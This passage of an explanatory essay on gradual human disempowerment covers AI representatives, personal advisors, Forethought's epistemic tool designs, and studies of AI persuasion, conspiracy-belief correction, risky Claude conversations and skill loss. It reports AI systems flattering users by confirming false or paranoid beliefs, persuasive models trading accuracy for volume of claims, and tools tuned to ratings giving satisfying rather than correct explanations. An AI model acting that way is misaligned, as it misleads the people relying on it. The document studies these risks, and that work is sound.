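People have twice as much power as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 37.5%. The shares depend only on the ratio between the multipliers. If people start with 60%, their share drops below half once the multiplier for corporations and states is more than one and a half times their own.

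The calculation counts none of a corporation's power as belonging to people. One reader asked Kulveit why companies would end up acting in ways that were catastrophic for their shareholders. If they wouldn't, some of the corporations' 100 units should count as the shareholders', though this would do little for people who own few or no shares. Another reader, citing the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, said that large fortunes grow more efficiently than small ones. If so, the richest people could leave almost everyone else behind even if only individuals had AI advisors and all the advisors were equally intelligent at first.

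Equal representatives would also have trouble working together. A corporation can design its AIs to share information and follow one plan, but the representatives of a thousand citizens serve people who want different things. A third reader replied that representatives could still coordinate much better than human negotiators if the people they served shared some values. Kulveit's research group had tried to study how AIs bargain and compromise, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Kulveit describes his own view as a bet.

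Kulveit grants that AI representatives would help somewhat, and that people would be worse off if only corporations and states had them. He thinks people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. One reader had already proposed a version of this, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI that can be adjusted to their values, and the AIs debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The reader thought the government would also have to ban privately run AIs, since rich and reckless people would otherwise gain an advantage. Such a ban might keep the representatives equal, but citizens would then rely on the state to provide the AIs meant to protect them from it.

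None of this would correct preferences that had already drifted. Kulveit ends the post by calling this the weak point of almost all purely economic remedies. He also promises a second post on cultural evolution, a subject he later took up in the essay about the Xhosa.

### Could a small budget for pro-human culture be enough?

The reader who objected to Kulveit's comparison with British kings also gave a reason to think that people could compete with much richer opponents. This reader suggested that kings and aristocrats gave up power partly because they read commoners who argued against their power, and some were sincerely convinced. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although it would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy. It tolerated his hostile opinions because writers that witty were scarce.

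AI could end that scarcity. The reader imagined groups who want humans to keep power funding 1% of the AIs that make content, and groups who want AI to have power funding the other 99%. Even a small share of the resources might be enough to make content about as engaging as it can be. Both sides' content would then be about equally engaging, and the pro-human side would win if people found it more appealing. The reader also hoped that free debate would persuade people to give up power only if that were right, as Voltaire had been right about a good deal.

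Experiments would need to test whether persuasive content levels off in this way. Even if it does, people may see much more content from one side than from the other, despite equal quality. Someone whose feed drew evenly on everything available would see 99 items from one side for every item from the other. A personal advisor could correct that by searching for what its user prefers. But the argument also assumes that people still prefer the pro-human side, and Kulveit expects AI-made culture to change that preference. A small budget would therefore help most in the early years, while people still had the preference.

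Duvenaud later listed a ban on AI that optimises culture among the requirements for a stable world that preserved humans, in a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AI:AM #4*. Such a ban could protect people who feel no need for an advisor, but it would be hard to draft because recommendation algorithms already optimise what people see.

### Advisors that know their users too well

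An advisor that helps people judge culture may also be one of the main ways culture reaches them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people who once fought over Wikipedia articles to set the narrative on a controversial topic would now do better to control how ChatGPT frames it.

Two philosophers have debated whether a better design could prevent this. In 2025 Benjamin Lang proposed personalized advisors that reason with their users about what they value and who they hope to become. Matthieu Queloz objected that where power is unequal, others could use such advisors to manipulate their users. Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026) that a genuine personalized advisor would take in information only from its user, which would leave companies and governments no direct way to interfere.

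Lang admits that it would be hard to verify that a supposedly personal advisor was not secretly promoting someone else's values. The advisor also needs some commitments that the user did not choose. It needs a view of logic to spot contradictions, a view of evidence to weigh what the user tells it, and a theory of how values change to judge whether a new wish is a step forward or a lapse. Lang compares them to propositions that people must exempt from doubt to have an intelligible conversation, and suggests that some of these commitments may warrant disclosure.

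The theory of changing values matters most for cultural drift, because it determines whether the advisor treats a new enthusiasm as growth or as a sign that someone has manipulated its user. Limiting the advisor to information from its user would not help much, because Lang wants users to keep freely exchanging ideas with the world around them, and AI-made culture could still reach the advisor that way.

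Queloz also worried about the advisor's memory. In a dispute over what someone really values, the advisor could answer that the person had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's view was an outlier. The advisor might be wrong, but few people could argue with such a record. Lang thinks strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and compares it to hearing the same thing from 30 close friends and relatives or finding the pattern in one's own diary. But 30 friends are at least partly independent of one another, whereas a flaw in one advisor could affect its reading of all 132 occasions.

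Queloz's last objection was that personal advice might turn political problems into private ones, so that oppressed people would try to change themselves instead of the government. Lang replied that this depends on the user's own values. Some users would treat oppression as a psychological obstacle, while others would use the advisor to become more politically aware. An advisor that pushed everyone towards politics would no longer be personalized. But Lang agreed with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms that govern advisors.

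An advisor's long memory, which worries Queloz, could also protect people from cultural drift. An advisor that had known someone for twenty years could point out that she used to care about her neighbours and her choir, and ask whether she had meant to stop. But if someone had lived with AI-made culture since childhood, the advisor would have no record of what they cared about before it.

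## Do AI tools improve people's judgement in practice?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out what better epistemic tools would look like. In the overview of its series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought imagines people going through that transition "with our eyes open". Three of the designs are directly relevant to the objection that better advice and information would let people correct course.

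### Notes, track records and forecasts

The social network X lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if many readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have begun to write some of these notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending this system to the whole web. An AI would draft a note on a questionable claim, and a classifier would predict whether readers with different views would find it helpful. If the classifier predicted that they would, the reader's browser would show the note at once, and readers' actual ratings would later correct the classifier. Forethought estimates a cost of roughly one to ten cents for a tweet-length text, which is trivial for anything that thousands of people read.

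A note that readers find helpful may still be false. Requiring agreement among people who usually disagree filters out partisan notes, but it lets through any mistake that both sides share. It is also a poor defence against slow cultural change, because if everyone's assumptions have moved in the same direction, readers will see nothing wrong with a note based on them.

Forethought's reliability tracker would assess speakers instead of single claims. Software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person later did. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Pundits could protect their scores by saying only dull things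 or by deleting old mistakes, so the tracker would also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes past statements. Forethought suggests that users might choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That could make the scores easier to accept, but people who trust different sources could then see different scores for the same politician.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes a forecasting tool as easy to use as a search engine. It would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, and estimate probabilities. A related tool would let people explore scenarios. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, AIs would play the people and organisations involved, and another AI would judge what happened next. After hundreds of runs, the tool would report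 which outcomes were common and what they depended on.

Forethought thinks basic versions of both tools could be built now, and it rates current AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. The polished versions, however, are still proposals. Forethought says they could help people steer away from gradual disempowerment, which it considers very difficult to notice and stop without the awareness such tools would provide. It expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, and warns that people could also use the tools to scheme against everyone else.

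### How such tools could fail

Coding assistants are good partly because developers can check whether a program works. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that many epistemic tools have no such test. If a tool is supposed to clarify a confused debate, its developers may have to ask people whether it did, and people are bad at telling a correct explanation from a satisfying one. Training the tool on their ratings could make it extremely good at giving satisfying explanations, whether or not they are correct. Long-range forecasts can be checked, but only decades later.

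A forecast about human influence over culture would have both problems, since people also disagree about what would count as losing influence. A forecasting tool could earn a reputation for accuracy on elections and inflation, and people might then trust it on a question where it has no record.

A poor tool could also become entrenched. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre tool that arrives early may keep its users after better ones appear. Its owner would have a commercial reason to let it recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought's main remedy is to build tools that outsiders can audit. It doesn't want careful developers to hold back for fear of entrenching something imperfect, because some tool will arrive first anyway.

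Duvenaud expects people to keep finding AIs the most trustworthy source they have, even after hearing about the AIs' biases and sometimes noticing them. He compares AIs to Wikipedia, which he considers obviously biased on many politicised topics but still the best source for anyone who doesn't know an expert. Choosing the best available source is sensible, so exposing an AI's biases might do little to reduce people's reliance on it. Unlike a chatbot's private answers, though, a Wikipedia article has a history that anyone can read and editors anyone can argue with in public.

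In a later essay, Forethought argues that good and bad ways of working out what is true both reinforce themselves. People who reason well and have good information can recognise what would improve their reasoning further, as they did in the Scientific Revolution. Cults reinforce bad reasoning by cutting members off from friends and relatives who might question the group. AI adds further feedback loops, because what models write becomes training data for later models, and early AIs shape what users expect and will pay for. An earlier version of the argument, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), included the more hopeful point that people may support a new way of finding the truth more readily before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict.

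Forethought also explains why these loops have not run to extremes so far. Deceiving a whole population takes many willing helpers and provokes opposition, and people learn to recognise new kinds of lies. AI could replace the helpers and change the lies faster than people learn to recognise them. This applies Kulveit and colleagues' argument about dependence on human work to propaganda. But the Scientific Revolution and cults are extreme cases, so they don't show how often such loops run away. If they often do, the first widely used tools matter a great deal, and Davidson's suggestion to leave much of the work until more powerful AI arrives looks riskier.

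### Can an AI talk people out of a false belief?

The best evidence that AI tools improve judgement comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI made believers less confident in those theories, by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. These effects are unusually large for an attempt to correct such beliefs.

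In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to investigate why this works. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI summarised the belief in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The average initial rating was about 81.

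| What participants received | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
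| One written message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 2 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing the facts made a clear difference, although each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points. Facts also lowered belief by about eight points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world. This is some evidence against Byrnes's worry that people will protect their cherished beliefs from an honest AI. But most participants still leaned towards believing the theory afterwards. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23.1% in the second.

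These results support the part of the objection that assumes a truthful warning can persuade people. They provide little evidence about whether people would ask for one, since the researchers recruited the participants and told the AI what to argue. Old conspiracy theories are also an easy case, because others have already collected the evidence against them. A warning about gradual disempowerment would concern events still unfolding.

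For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 believers in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 believers in theories about the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, all within eleven days of the event. In both groups, talking to an AI about the theory lowered belief by about seven points compared with talking to it about something else. A plain list of the known facts lowered belief less. So little was known about the man who shot at Trump that the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until the facts were clearer.

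The effects on later beliefs were mixed. When a gunman was found on Trump's property two months later, participants who had debated the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower.

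Urging people to wait for better evidence makes sense for most rumours, but it could be a mistake when the concern is a slow loss of influence, which might never produce clear evidence. Someone who says that institutions are slipping out of human control can sound much like a conspiracy theorist, even though gradual disempowerment involves no secret plotters. An AI that is good at calming suspicion might therefore calm suspicions that are justified.

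### The same skill without the truth

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average across versions of the experiment, people the AI tried to persuade moved 9.4 points further towards its position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

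Facts, or claims that looked like facts, again accounted for most of the persuasive effect. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, while telling the AI to supply plenty of information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-4o to pack in information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

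This weakens the inference from the conspiracy experiments. People who change their minds when an AI gives them facts are responding to evidence, but they can't check most of it during a nine-minute conversation. Building a persuasive AI also doesn't require a large model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, which raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The participants were paid, though, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

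None of these experiments measures an effect on a culture. They compare people who talked to an AI with people in the same society who did not, so they cannot detect any shift that AI-written media had already caused equally in both groups. Changes in individuals can also cancel out or build on one another once people talk. The group experiments that Guilbeault and colleagues reviewed suggest that even weak biases can decide what a group settles on. A shift of a few points per person could therefore have a large effect if most people consult the same few models, but very little if rival AIs push in opposite directions.

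### What people ask AI for

Outside experiments, users decide what to ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Its co-authors include Douglas and Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. The study looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. AI models rated the risk in each conversation from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

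Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those about software. The AI more often enthusiastically confirmed what users already believed than made things up, which it seldom did. Some of these users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Users also asked the AI whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and usually accepted its judgement.

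This supports the objection's assumption that people will consult AI, at least about their private lives, but it weakens the assumption that the AI they consult will be truthful. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence for the fear that truthful AI will not sell, although people who rate conversations may not be typical. Immediate ratings also can't capture later regret. Some users sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and came back to say "it wasn't me". Risky conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

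The study has no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these users would have got worse advice elsewhere. Friends also tell people that their former partners were toxic. The study also counts single conversations and doesn't measure effects on culture. Sharma and colleagues suggest how such conversations might affect culture. Teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone before AIs replace people outright. If the people in those teams let the AI make the value judgements, work still credited to people could drift away from human values.

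### When the AI is taken away

An advisor might improve every decision and still leave its user less able to decide without it. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students learned a new mathematical concept. Some practised without AI, some with an AI that would solve the problems for them, and others with an AI tutor that probed what they knew and helped them fill the gaps. Students whose AI would solve the problems did better than the unaided group during practice, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. Those who had used the tutor did no worse on the test than the unaided group.

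Experienced people may lose skills too. The review also covers a study of endoscopists looking for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they got an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed.

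Another experiment in the review is more relevant to culture. People read up on a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice to a friend without help. Those who had used the AI wrote shorter, less distinctive advice, which raters found less helpful. If many people learn this way, their writing may become more alike even when they write without AI, but the experiment studied individuals and could not show that.

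Cash and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they hand over to AI, but think basic abilities such as attention and working memory may decline less. None of these studies tested the skill that matters most to the objection, which is judging whether an advisor is right. People who have lost that skill cannot safely overrule or replace the AI.

In June 2026, one user of AI assistants argued that good advice makes people stop practising their own judgement. Each time the advice works, the assistant looks more reliable and people's own judgement seems less worth the effort, so they ask again and practise less. The writer argued that a bad assistant would annoy people into staying alert. But an assistant that picks restaurants and suppliers and rewrites emails rarely fails as obviously as a wrong map, which leaves its reader in the wrong town. The writer was about 80% confident that good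 advice leads to more delegation in this way, but only about 40% confident that this adds up to lasting disempowerment rather than ordinary convenience.

As a precaution, the writer drafts important decisions before asking the AI. A tool could build in that habit. The students who used the tutor show that people can get help from an AI without losing the skill. But a tutor is slower than an AI that just gives the answer, and a user in a hurry can switch to the faster one.
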